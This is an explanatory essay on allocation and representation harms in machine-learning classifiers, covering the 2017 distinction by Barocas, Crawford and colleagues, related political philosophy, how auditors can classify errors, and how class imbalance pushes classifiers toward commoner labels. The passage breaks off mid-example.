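# Allocation harms and representation harms in machine learning classifiers, and how a shortage of examples causes both

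## The two kinds of harm and where the distinction comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list: a photograph gets "cat" or "dog", a loan application gets "approve" or "decline". Researchers who study the social effects of such programs sort the damage they can do into two kinds. An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job interview, a loan or bail. A representation harm occurs when a system portrays a social group as lesser, stereotypes it or fails to recognise it. (Many authors write "allocative" or "allocational" for the one and "representational" for the other. The meaning is the same.)

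One system can cause both kinds of harm. For example, a recruiting site might fill its search results using a classifier that reads short biographies and assigns each an occupation. Suppose the site receives two complaints. A qualified paralegal, who supports attorneys, never appears when recruiters search for paralegals because the classifier labeled her biography "attorney". Several women doctors are listed as nurses, while men with nearly identical biographies are listed as doctors.

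The paralegal has lost chances to be seen by recruiters, and perhaps a job. If that loss is unfair, it is an allocation harm. The doctors' wrong label repeats an old assumption about women in medicine to everybody who browses the site. That is a representation harm, and it would exist even if no recruiter ever ran a search. But the label also removes the doctors from searches for "doctor", so they lose opportunities too. Because one system can cause both kinds of harm, an auditor who classifies it under only one will overlook the other.

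### The 2017 paper and the keynote

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocation harms from representation harms in a 2017 conference paper, which Crawford lists among her publications as "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning". The paper was first presented to historians of computing on 29 October 2017, at SIGCIS's *Measure, Model, Mix* conference in Philadelphia. According to *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of research on such harms, they were the first to discuss allocation harm among machine learning researchers.

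The idea spread about five weeks later, when Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the largest machine learning conference. Nearly 8,000 people attended the conference, and the talk contained no equations, according to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

Crawford explained what prompted the work in a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2018). She and her three co-authors had reviewed the existing computer science papers on bias, which focused on economic harm and counted a system as biased if it denied somebody a job, bail or credit. This definition excluded systems that demeaned a whole community without denying anyone anything.

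The word "bias" made the problem worse because it has two meanings. In statistics it means a systematic error of estimation, as when a face recogniser trained on one racial group loses accuracy on a more diverse population. In law and ordinary speech it means prejudice. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) warned of a temptation, or even a vested interest, to limit the discussion to the statistical sense because it sounds neutral. According to Packt Hub's published notes on the keynote, Crawford got around this by defining bias as "a skew that produces a type of harm", which makes it necessary to specify the types of harm.

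In a talk quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said an allocation harm is when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Taken literally, that covers every loan decision, including correct refusals. Crawford's example, a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women, implies a narrower definition. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) makes it explicit by requiring that the system *unfairly* deprive people who belong to particular social groups. Representation harms, in Crawford's words, "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and they can occur whether or not the system withholds anything.

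Crawford listed five types of representation harm:

- Stereotyping. Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, and Google Translate, which had to pick "he" or "she" in English, picked by stereotype.
- Recognition, or rather its failure. In the narrow sense this is a technical matter of whether software detects a face. Nikon's camera software took Asian faces to be blinking, and HP's had trouble with darker skin. In the broad sense it concerns dignity, and whether a system treats someone as a person at all.
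- Denigration, the use of offensive labels or suggestions, such as the endings a search engine once proposed for "jews should".
- Under-representation. An image search for CEOs turned up a single woman, at the bottom of the page.
- Ex-nomination, the least familiar term. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains it as making one category the norm by leaving it unnamed, so that there are politicians and there are "female politicians".

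Later authors have added types and disagreed about the boundaries between them. Crawford's fourth type, under-representation, concerns what a system shows. Engineers also use the word when a group or class has few examples in the training data. Scarce data can cause a system to show a group less often, but a search engine with millions of photographs of women executives could still rank them last.

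The keynote also contrasted how the two harms behave over time. An allocation harm happens at the moment of a decision, in a discrete transaction, and is easy to count, while a representation harm spreads slowly across a culture through attitudes and beliefs and is hard to formalise or track. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, suspect that this difficulty is why machine learning researchers had largely neglected representation harms. Fairlearn, a widely available toolkit, has a similar emphasis. Its documentation, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, recommends the toolkit mainly for allocation harms and quality-of-service harms (a system works less well for one group than for another, whether or not it allocates anything), on the ground that these are easiest to measure.

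The contrast is useful but a little too simple, because both kinds of harm include effects that are hard to count. Women doctors whom the site lists as nurses are as easy to count as the missing paralegals. It is harder to measure whether people who see those labels come to think differently about women in medicine. With allocation, the site's operators can log who appeared in a search but seldom know who would have got the job.

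### Whether representation lies at the root of allocation

According to Dobbe and colleagues, Crawford's keynote also ranked the two harms, placing the biases that cause representation harm "at the root of all forms of allocative harm". The supporting example was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of the advertisements that appear beside searches for people's names. Names that sound Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Such an advertisement doesn't itself withhold anything, but an employer who looks up an applicant sees the name next to a hint of an arrest record, and may believe the hint and reject the applicant.

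Representation harms plausibly lead to allocation harms, but the claim that they lie behind all of them is hard to defend. A lender's model can refuse people unfairly because their records are missing, or because its builders chose a poor stand-in for creditworthiness, without any demeaning portrayal being involved. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) identifies seven sources of harm across data collection, development and deployment. The abstract of the NeurIPS keynote itself, *The Trouble with Bias*, also lists several possible causes, including the training data, the model and the system's goals. One could defend "all" by tracing the missing records back to old judgements about who was worth recording, but that would make it a claim about a society's history, which no audit of a single classifier could confirm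 or refute.

Later work mostly keeps a weaker version of this claim. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representation harms as "often upstream" of allocation harms and also harmful in themselves. *Fairness in representation* (2019) defines two notions of stereotyping mathematically and traces how each can lead to allocation harm at a later stage of a system, though it demonstrates the remedies on synthetic data. Representation harm can therefore lead to allocation harm, but an auditor has to find out whether it does in a given hiring tool.

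### Three early cases

Amazon's recruiting tool became the standard example of allocation harm, although the story broke after the keynote. In October 2018, Reuters reported that the company had abandoned an experimental system that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They corrected for that word but could not be sure that the system wouldn't find other ways to screen out women. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If so, the case documents how an allocation harm arises, but nobody has shown that any particular applicant suffered one.

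Image search results for occupations are an example of representation harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* cites a 2015 finding by Kay, Matuszek and Munson that a search for "doctor" returned more men than women. Crawford told Microsoft Research that a search for "CEO" returned white men in suits, and that the first woman was quite often a Barbie doll. Gizmodo reported that Google later changed its results to make them more balanced, and Crawford used the change to raise the harder question of whose idea of neutral the results should follow. Results in proportion to the actual workforce would still show mostly men as chief executives, while an even split would give an inaccurate picture of the workforce. A search engine has to choose between these options, and neither is a technical default.

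In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". No one lost a loan or a job because of the error. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) files the case under denigration, but it fits recognition in the broad sense equally well, since the software failed to recognise the people in the pictures as human. The label also repeated a centuries-old racist comparison, which is why it did more damage than labelling a dog as a wolf would. Google responded by removing the label "gorilla" from the product, which stopped the insult but did not show whether the underlying model had got any better at telling the images apart.

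### Distribution and recognition in political philosophy

Political philosophers had been arguing over a similar pair of wrongs since the 1990s. Theories of distributive justice deal with who should have goods such as income, offices and schooling. Iris Marion Young objected in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that this leaves out wrongs that redistributing goods would not fix. One of them, "cultural imperialism", occurs when a dominant group's experience is taken as the universal norm, so that other groups become invisible while also standing out as deviant. Crawford's ex-nomination is very similar to this.

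Nancy Fraser's essay "From Redistribution to Recognition?" (1995) separated economic injustice, which calls for redistribution, from cultural injustice, which calls for recognition. Her examples of cultural injustice include invisibility and routine disparagement in stereotyped public portrayals. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians had become too absorbed in compensating people for bad luck. On her view, which philosophers call relational equality, the aim is a society whose members relate to one another as equals, and the distribution of goods matters largely because it affects those relations.

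In these terms, an allocation harm concerns distribution and a representation harm concerns a group's standing. Anderson's view explains why a degrading label is wrong even when nobody loses a good because of it, which the two-way split alone does not. It also blurs the split a little, because an allocation can itself lower a group's standing. A bank that keeps refusing mortgages to women deprives them of houses and also treats them as lesser citizens.

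Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether one problem is the root of the other. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), Axel Honneth held that conflicts over distribution are fundamentally conflicts over recognition, and Fraser replied that neither reduces to the other. Crawford's strong claim resembles Honneth's position. Fraser's position is the safer working assumption for an audit, because the auditor must then look for each harm separately. These parallels don't show that the 2017 distinction came from philosophy, and Crawford named a review of computer science papers as the starting point.

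### From training data to a label

A classifier learns from training data, a collection of inputs paired with their correct answers. Here each input is a biography, each answer is a label such as "paralegal", and all the biographies with the same label form a class. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its answers match the correct ones more often.

A model has little chance to learn what its examples leave out. Packt Hub's notes describe Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known set of photographs, as 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and a system trained on it will work best for faces like those. Large datasets can also leave people out. In the podcast, Crawford gave the example of Twitter data, where hundreds of thousands of messages could all come from affluent city-dwellers. In Microsoft's *Debugging data*, Wallach advises anyone who builds a dataset to ask whether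 it represents the population they want to model. That is good advice, but a representative dataset can still contain too few examples of a small group. If one worker in a hundred is a paralegal, a representative sample of 10,000 workers contains about 100 paralegals, which may be too few to learn from.

In the first of its two stages, the model turns the biography into a learned representation, a list of typically hundreds of numbers called a vector. Training tends to give similar inputs similar vectors. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains that words used in similar contexts also end up with vectors that are close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that these distances also reflect social patterns, with men's names closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about home and family. A résumé screener that measured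 how "professional" a candidate was by closeness to career words could therefore mark women down for their names alone.

A common measure of closeness is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ it is 0.2.

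In the second stage, the model's last layer, the classifier head, turns the vector into a label. It has weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, computes the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for the biography's vector $h$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The model can mislabel a paralegal as an attorney for two reasons. Her vector may lie among the attorneys' vectors, where no simple head could separate it from them, or the two groups' vectors may be well separated, with the head's boundary between them in the wrong place.

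"Representation" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A representation harm concerns how a system's outputs portray people. A learned representation is a vector that the model computes internally and users never see. The model always computes this vector before the label because engineers build it that way, so the order doesn't support Crawford's claim that harmful depictions come before unfair decisions.

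Auditors tally the resulting errors in a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, how often the classifier predicted each label. Suppose a test on 1,000 legal biographies came out like this:

| True class | Predicted "attorney" | Predicted "paralegal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Paralegal | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true positive rate of a class is the share of its real members that the classifier labels correctly. For attorneys it is 880 out of 900, or about 98%, and for paralegals it is 60%. Overall accuracy is 94%, but a program that always answered "attorney" would reach 90%.

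### A rare class and a rare group within a class

The paralegals in this table belong to a rare class, meaning that the label itself has few examples. The women doctors' complaint may have a different cause. Suppose the test contains plenty of surgeons, 400 men and 100 women, and the classifier gets 360 of the men and 70 of the women right. The true positive rate for surgeons as a whole is 86%, and an ordinary confusion matrix shows nothing alarming. The gap appears only when the auditor splits the row by gender, which gives 90% for men and 70% for women. Women here are a rare group within a common class, and collecting more surgeons' biographies may do little for them if four in five of the new ones are again men's.

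A classifier that often misses members of a rare class can harm a social group even without such a gap. Suppose that 85 of the 100 paralegals are women and that the classifier finds 60% of the women and 60% of the men. Of the 40 paralegals missing from the recruiter's search, 34 are women. An auditor would overlook this harm by comparing men and women only within each occupation, and would overlook the harm to women surgeons by checking only the totals for each occupation.

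Both kinds of scarcity can also affect the same people. Those paralegals include 15 men in a test of 1,000. One biography therefore changes the men's true positive rate by almost seven percentage points, so the audit can hardly measure how the classifier treats them.

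## Deciding which harm a classifier's error involves

Counting a classifier's errors doesn't settle what harm they do, because the same error can do different harm in different products. An auditor can usually work it out by asking four questions about each kind of error:

1. What do people use the output for? A label may decide who appears in a search, or it may only caption a picture.
2. Who sees it? The audience could be a recruiter, the public, the person whom the label describes, or nobody.
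3. Who loses what, and is the loss unfair?
4. Does the loss fall on an individual or on the standing of a group?

The second half of question 3 needs the most argument. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that most writing on harmful algorithms never defines harm. They borrow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment. A system that picks an employee for a layoff on good grounds harms that employee without wronging them. An allocation harm is unfair by definition, so it must be both a harm and a wrong. An auditor who has shown that someone lost an interview must therefore also show why the loss was unjust.

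### Four errors

| Error | What the output does | Who sees it | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paralegal gets the label "attorney" in a recruiter's database | Filters searches | Recruiters | The paralegal loses chances of an interview |
| A woman doctor gets the tag "nurse" in a photo library | Captions and sorts pictures | Anyone who browses | Women doctors lose standing |
| A hiring tool uses the same tag to rank candidates | Moves candidates up or down | Recruiters, or only the software | The doctor loses a place on the shortlist |
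| A test run produces wrong labels that nobody reads or uses | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody loses anything yet |

If the paralegal's individual loss is unfair, it is an allocation harm on the broader definition. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* uses a narrower definition, which requires a loss to members of a social group. Paralegals are an occupation, so on that definition one misfiled biography is only a mistake, even if it is a serious loss for her. The case for calling it an allocation harm is stronger if, as in the earlier example, most of the paralegals the classifier misses are women. The error shows little sign of a representation harm, since "attorney" is the higher-status label. The reverse error is more worrying, because a classifier that keeps labeling women attorneys as paralegals repeats an old assumption about who does which job.

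When photo software tags a woman doctor as a nurse, the tag does not deny her a job, but it can reach many people because image tags feed the software's search function and the descriptions that blind users rely on. According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a representation harm concerns a group's standing and so affects every member, including women doctors who appear in none of the pictures. One wrong tag is therefore weak evidence of this harm, since the software might also tag male doctors as nurses. The auditor has to show that it makes this mistake more often with women.

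When a hiring tool ranks candidates by the same tag, the doctor can lose a job, which is an allocation harm. If recruiters also see the tag, the representation harm remains too. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) say that a system *entrenches* a social hierarchy when its output reinforces that hierarchy, and *enacts* one when it distributes opportunities or resources along the hierarchy's lines. They add that a human reviewer may stand between the output and the enactment. Reviewers can change the outcome only if they sometimes overrule the ranking, so the auditor should find out whether those at the hiring firm ever do.

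The unread test labels are the hardest case. They leave nobody worse off, so on Feinberg's account they cause no harm. Diberardino and colleagues argue that a person can be wronged without necessarily being harmed. In their example, a company's algorithm rejects a job seeker for belonging to a protected class, but the job seeker never wanted that job and happily takes one elsewhere. That company made a decision about the applicant, though, whereas nobody has used the test labels to decide anything, so it is hard to say that the labels even wrong anyone. They also hold that developers shouldn't build a system if they can reasonably foresee that it will wrong people, and errors in a test run are useful evidence for foreseeing this. An auditor should record such errors as a risk and say what would turn them into a harm, such as connecting the classifier to the recruiters' search.

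### Three senses of "representation"

Some authors hold that a distorted vector inside the classifier is already a representation harm, whatever label the classifier outputs. That claim is hard to assess because the literature uses "representation" to mean learned vectors, the way outputs portray people, and a group's or class's share of the training data (as in "under-representation").

*An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2023) reports that under-representation of a class in the training data makes its learned representations collapse towards those of a similar class. The paper calls this collapse a representation harm and cites Crawford's keynote, which was about depictions. In its opening example, automobiles are the scarce class, and their representations collapse towards those of trucks. The paper describes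 this as stereotyping, but automobiles have no social standing to lose, so the collapse can't be a representation harm in Crawford's sense.

A system's data, its vectors and what it shows people can each go wrong without the others. If a developer puts a racial slur on the list of available tags, the system can demean people even if its data is balanced and its vectors are well separated. The vectors of a class with few examples may still be well separated from the rest if nothing else in the data resembles that class. Even when vectors collapse, the system depicts nobody until it shows someone a label, a ranking or a list of matches.

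### Whether a distorted vector is itself a harm

The argument for calling it a harm starts from the idea that a stereotype is wrong even before anyone acts on it. *Fairness in representation* uses Crawford's example of a dataset that represents Black people as inherently more criminal, and counts this as a harm whether or not an employer ever uses the dataset. The paper is mostly about features that people record before any model is trained, but the same reasoning applies to learned vectors. On its account, stereotyping moves the description of each member of a group towards one supposedly typical member, which makes the description of the individual false. Similarly, most people would object to having a false police file even if no officer had opened it yet.

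Maity and colleagues add a practical reason. Developers often train one model to produce vectors and then build many classifiers that use them. A distortion in the vectors can therefore affect all of the classifiers, and repairing one classifier doesn't correct the vectors.

Corvi and colleagues instead locate the harm in an output's effects on the world. They start from speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters words (the locution), makes a request by uttering them (the illocution), and may cause the salt to arrive (the perlocution). A system's behaviour, such as stereotyping a group, corresponds to the request, while the harm corresponds to the salt's arrival because it is a real-world effect. The harm is representational because the effects include entrenching a harmful hierarchy. Other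 effects, on what people believe or how they feel, may follow at once or later.

On this account a hidden vector doesn't qualify, because no one reads it. Corvi and colleagues refuse to credit software with intentions, so they make the meaning of an output depend on the person who reads and interprets it. They write about systems that generate language, but they note that image tags can count as generated language, and an occupation label is much the same. Their theory is less clear about a label that no one reads. They say that entrenchment happens when the system produces its output, which suggests that even an unread label could entrench a hierarchy. But this conflicts with their point about readers, and requiring a reader seems to fit the rest of the theory better.

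The best argument for Corvi and colleagues' approach is that a system's behaviour and its effects need different evidence. An earlier taxonomy by Su Lin Blodgett listed people's reduced ability to take part in public debate alongside stereotyping and erasure. Corvi and colleagues point out that nobody could detect reduced participation by inspecting outputs. Detecting it would take studies of how people behave over time.

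In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that representation harm consists of changes in what people believe, feel, pay attention to or consider possible, and that hostile behaviour is only a symptom. This uses "representation" in a fourth sense, that of mental representation. Suppose an algorithm mistakenly rates someone a credit risk but the lender approves the loan anyway. The applicant loses nothing material but may think less of themselves because of the rating.

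They make three main arguments. First, different mental changes can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't identify the harm. Second, most existing definitions rely on a correlation between skewed outputs and social inequalities, without evidence that the outputs cause anything. Third, an unflattering association is not always objectionable. A model that treats less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and deleting the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

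One difficulty with this view is that people get used to a classifier's errors. A woman who has always seen women doctors tagged as nurses might notice nothing and feel no worse. Chien and Danks can answer that the tags may have narrowed the careers she considers, which is a change whether or not she feels it. But they concede that surveying users after every interaction would introduce biases and irritate people, so to detect such changes researchers will often have to infer them from behaviour.

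For an audit, it makes most sense to treat a distorted vector as a possible cause of harm. The comparison with a police file only partly holds, because officers keep files to consult and believe them, while most vectors are an intermediate step in a calculation. If the classifier head still separates two classes whose vectors have moved closer together, no label changes and nobody is affected. Maity and colleagues are more cautious at one point, where they find that women attorneys' vectors lie closer to women paralegals' than to men attorneys' and call this closeness a "warning sign" of gender stereotyping.

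An important exception is products that use the distances between vectors directly, such as a recruiting site that lists "similar candidates". If that list shows women attorneys next to paralegals and men attorneys next to other attorneys, recruiters see the distortion without a classifier assigning any label. The vectors are effectively the output, so the auditor should ask the four questions about the vectors.

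### Types of representation harm

Once an auditor suspects a representation harm, the next step is to say which type. Crawford's list of five has competitors, and the most useful one for classifiers is probably the list of four in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which deals with software that tags images:

- Reifying a social group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Software that sorts faces into men and women assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two.
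- Stereotyping applies an over-generalised belief that helps keep a group in a lower position. The tag "nurse" on women doctors is one example. Correct tags can do it too, if the software tends to mention men's professions and women's looks.
- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect, as when the software tags a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".
- Erasing means failing to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity. Software erases Muslims if it doesn't apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs. It can also erase the point of a picture by tagging a suffragists' march "people", "walking" and "street".

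The paper separately discusses systems that sort people into social groups without their awareness, involvement or consent, which denies them the ability to identify themselves. This is not on the list because it harms individuals, but patterns of it can lead to all four types of harm listed. They can also lead to allocation harms, since making somebody's group membership visible may expose them to surveillance or cause them to lose a job.

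Auditors can cause this harm themselves. To compare a classifier's treatment of women and men, they need to know each person's gender, and they often infer it. In the biographies that Maity and colleagues study, for instance, gender comes from the pronouns in the text. Auditors may have no better source, but inferring gender assigns one to people whom nobody asked, and a two-way split leaves out those who are neither women nor men. Auditors should disclose both limits.

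Corvi and colleagues keep stereotyping, demeaning and erasing but redefine them. They object that the usual definition of stereotyping, a fixed and overgeneralised belief about a group, describes a state of mind and doesn't specify what it looks like in language, so the people who label examples fall back on intuition. Their definitions rely on what an utterance implies about similarity and difference:

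- A stereotyping utterance presents a group's members as like one another and unlike outsiders, and makes some characteristic a mark of genuine membership. An example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine. The characteristic can be flattering or neutral.
- A demeaning utterance also sets a group apart and takes power from it, but doesn't make any characteristic a test of genuine membership. Their example is a remark that bisexual people are messed up.
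- An erasing utterance takes power from a group by making a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

They also treat the other two harms as consequences. Reifying a group results from stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it, and denying self-identification results from describing individuals as members of groups. This reverses the order in the image-tagging paper, where denying self-identification can lead to the other harms.

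These definitions work well for sentences but poorly for a classifier that outputs one word about one person. Corvi and colleagues contrast the claim that women are terrible at maths, which stereotypes women, with the claim that Sally is terrible at maths, which may be true of her and doesn't mention her gender. They class the second as a harm to an individual, not a fairness-related harm. By the same reasoning, the tag "nurse" on one doctor's photograph would not stereotype women. The stereotype appears only in the pattern, when the software repeatedly tags men doctors correctly and women doctors incorrectly. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework looks at particular utterances and would need adapting to cover patterns. An auditor of an occupation classifier will therefore do better with the image-tagging paper's broader definitions, which allow for patterns. The newer definitions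 suit a chatbot or written descriptions of candidates better.

### Quality of service and other categories

Some errors harm people without allocating anything or portraying anyone. Suppose the recruiting site reads each new member's biography and fills in the "occupation" box, which the member can correct before anyone else sees it. At the rates in the earlier surgeon example, one in ten men and three in ten women have to correct the box. The product works less well for women, which is a quality-of-service harm, but no recruiter has passed anyone over. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* traces such gaps to developers who optimise a model for the users they imagine.

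Researchers disagree about how to classify quality-of-service harms, which arise when a system performs better for some social groups than for others. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, count these differences in performance as representation harms. Corvi and colleagues count them as allocation harms, because a system that works better for some groups distributes a benefit unequally. Both views have some merit. Persistent failure can amount to erasure, as when tagging software recognises objects photographed in rich countries but misses those in poor ones. Time spent correcting a form is a small burden that falls unequally. A separate category is the most practical choice, since an auditor can then report the gap before knowing whether it also deprives anyone of a job or lowers a group's standing.

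*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts harms into five categories: representation, allocation, quality of service, interpersonal harms and harms to social systems. Interpersonal harms arise when a technology damages relations between people, for example by making harassment easier. Harms to social systems include growing inequality and instability. Neither of these last two categories fits well under allocation or representation. If a photo library's tags help a stalker find pictures of someone, that person is harmed without being refused anything or portrayed badly.

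The reviewers found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the works, and they advise against treating the categories as separate. For an occupation classifier, the first three categories will cover most complaints, but the last two are worth a quick check, especially if outsiders can search the labels.

### Naming the harm before measuring it

Researchers have often skipped this step. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software, all available by May 2020, and compared the harm each paper gave as its motivation with the harm its techniques addressed. Thirty papers cited allocation harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. Fifty cited stereotyping and 58 proposed a technique for it, so some papers addressed stereotyping without citing it as a motivation. Another 23 had a vague motivation or none.

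About one paper in six mentioned both a representation harm and a more distant allocation harm, usually a stereotype that might one day affect résumé screening. Many of these papers cited the imagined effect on hiring as a reason to study the stereotype, even when they did not measure that effect.

Blodgett and colleagues think this justification is unnecessary. Language is one of the main ways people label groups and pass on beliefs about them, so a demeaning output can help maintain a social hierarchy even if no particular decision follows from it. Their main example is African-American English, which many people still regard as bad English although linguists have shown that it is rule-governed. Software that detects offensive posts gives higher offensiveness scores to tweets written in it. On their view, these scores repeat the old judgement that the variety is offensive and uneducated,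 which is a harm in itself. People have long used the same judgement to penalise its speakers in schools, in court and when they look for housing. Blodgett and colleagues also warn that researchers who ignore this background may measure whatever is convenient.

A representation harm can be real even if it is hard to verify. A sceptic could argue that audits should measure only downstream effects, because anyone can count rejected applications but "maintaining a hierarchy" is too vague to check. This objection has some force. Even Chien and Danks, who take representation harms very seriously, complain that researchers assume the outputs cause social damage instead of showing it. But the survey suggests that researchers rarely apply the sceptic's standard even to allocation harms, where it fits best. Nearly all of the 30 papers that cited allocation harms offered no way to verify them.

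A sensible compromise is to match the evidence to the claim. An auditor who claims that a tag keeps women from getting jobs has to trace its effect on interviews or offers. Claiming that the tag stereotypes women requires showing the pattern in the outputs and explaining why it lowers women's standing. The auditor needs evidence about viewers only when claiming that the tag changed what they believe.

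Writing the claim down before choosing a test helps an auditor tell whether the test is suitable. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on large language models. They often couldn't use the published tests for representation harms, sometimes because the tests didn't meaningfully measure what they wanted to know. "The classifier is biased against women" is too vague to guide the choice of test, whereas "Recruiters who search for surgeons miss qualified women more often than qualified men" identifies the people affected, what they lose and which records to examine.

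## How scarcity makes a classifier choose the commoner class

*Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced a dataset of nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, which researchers still use to test occupation classifiers. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 32,607 attorneys (about 8.3% of the total) and 1,767 paralegals (about 0.45%) in it, or about 18.5 attorneys for every paralegal. An imbalance of this size can make a classifier mislabel most paralegals even if its code has no bugs and its vectors are as good as they could be.

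### How much evidence a rare class needs

Let $P(k)$ be the share of biographies that belong to class $k$, and $p(x \mid k)$ how common biographies like $x$ are within that class. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person described in $x$ belongs to class $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(k)\,p(x \mid k)}{p(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels in a comparison. "Paralegal" is the more probable label only if

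$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{paralegal})}{p(x \mid \text{attorney})} > \frac{P(\text{attorney})}{P(\text{paralegal})} \approx 18.5$$

The left side is the evidence ratio and the right side is the ratio of class frequencies. If a biography's wording is ten times as common among paralegals as among attorneys, "attorney" is still the better guess, because attorneys outnumber paralegals so heavily that about 65% of the people with such biographies are attorneys.

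Bayes' rule describes an ideal classifier, but ordinary training pushes a real one in the same direction. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that one can read a trained network's scores as estimates of $P(k \mid x)$, though often poor ones. Those estimates include the class frequencies, which the classifier head can store most simply in the offset $b_k$ that it adds to each class's score.

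*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) shows how this preference begins. Each training example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others. At the start of training, when the model gives all 28 occupations about the same probability, the net push on a class's offset is proportional to its share of the data minus 1/28, or 3.57%. That difference is +4.7 percentage points for attorneys and −3.1 for paralegals. The first update therefore favours attorneys before the model has learned anything about what either group writes.

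### An example with two bell curves

Suppose the classifier relies on a single number $x$, such as how much a biography talks about supporting other people's cases. Among attorneys $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and among paralegals a bell curve with mean $d$ and variance 1. The smaller $d$ is, the more alike the two occupations are. Dividing one curve by the other gives the evidence ratio:

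$$\frac{e^{-(x-d)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{\,dx - d^2/2}$$

Write $\eta$ for the frequency ratio. Setting the evidence ratio above $\eta$ and taking logarithms gives the boundary above which the classifier answers "paralegal":

$$x > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln \eta}{d}$$

*ImGCL* (2022) derives the same boundary. The share of paralegals above it, their true positive rate, is $\Phi(d/2 - \ln\eta/d)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. This agrees with the error formula for a rare class in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) when the formula's correction for sample size is set to one.

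When the two classes are equally frequent, $\ln\eta$ is 0, and for $d = 2$ the rate is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. When the ratio is 18.5 to 1, $\ln\eta$ is 2.92. The boundary then moves from 1 to 2.46, past the paralegal average of 2, and the rate drops to $\Phi(-0.46)$, or 32%. The last column uses the rounded shares.

| Distance $d$ | Paralegals recognised, equal frequencies | At 18.5 to 1 | At 20.75 to 1 (8.3% / 0.4%) |
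|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 32% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The boundary shifts by $\ln\eta$ multiplied by $1/d$, so the effects of rarity and similarity multiply. This is why the errors go to a related class and not simply to the largest one. Professors are the largest class in the dataset and outnumber paralegals 67 to 1, but if their biographies lay at a distance of 5 from paralegals', a classifier choosing between the two would still recognise 95% of the paralegals. When classes are alike, even a small imbalance can do damage. The classifier misses more than half of the rare class once $\ln\eta$ exceeds $d^2/2$, which happens at 7.4 to 1 for $d = 2$ and at only 1.6 to 1 for $d = 1$.

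The pattern also holds in real data, which is less tidy. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué took a balanced set of genomic data and changed only the class ratio, up to 400 to 1. Recognition of the rare class fell roughly as their theory predicted across several kinds of classifier, and it fell earlier in simple models such as logistic regression than in ensembles of decision trees.

### Accurate overall, and still unfair

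Always choosing the most probable class maximises overall accuracy, a standard result that *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) takes as its starting point. Consider 1,845 attorneys and 100 paralegals at a distance of $d = 1$:

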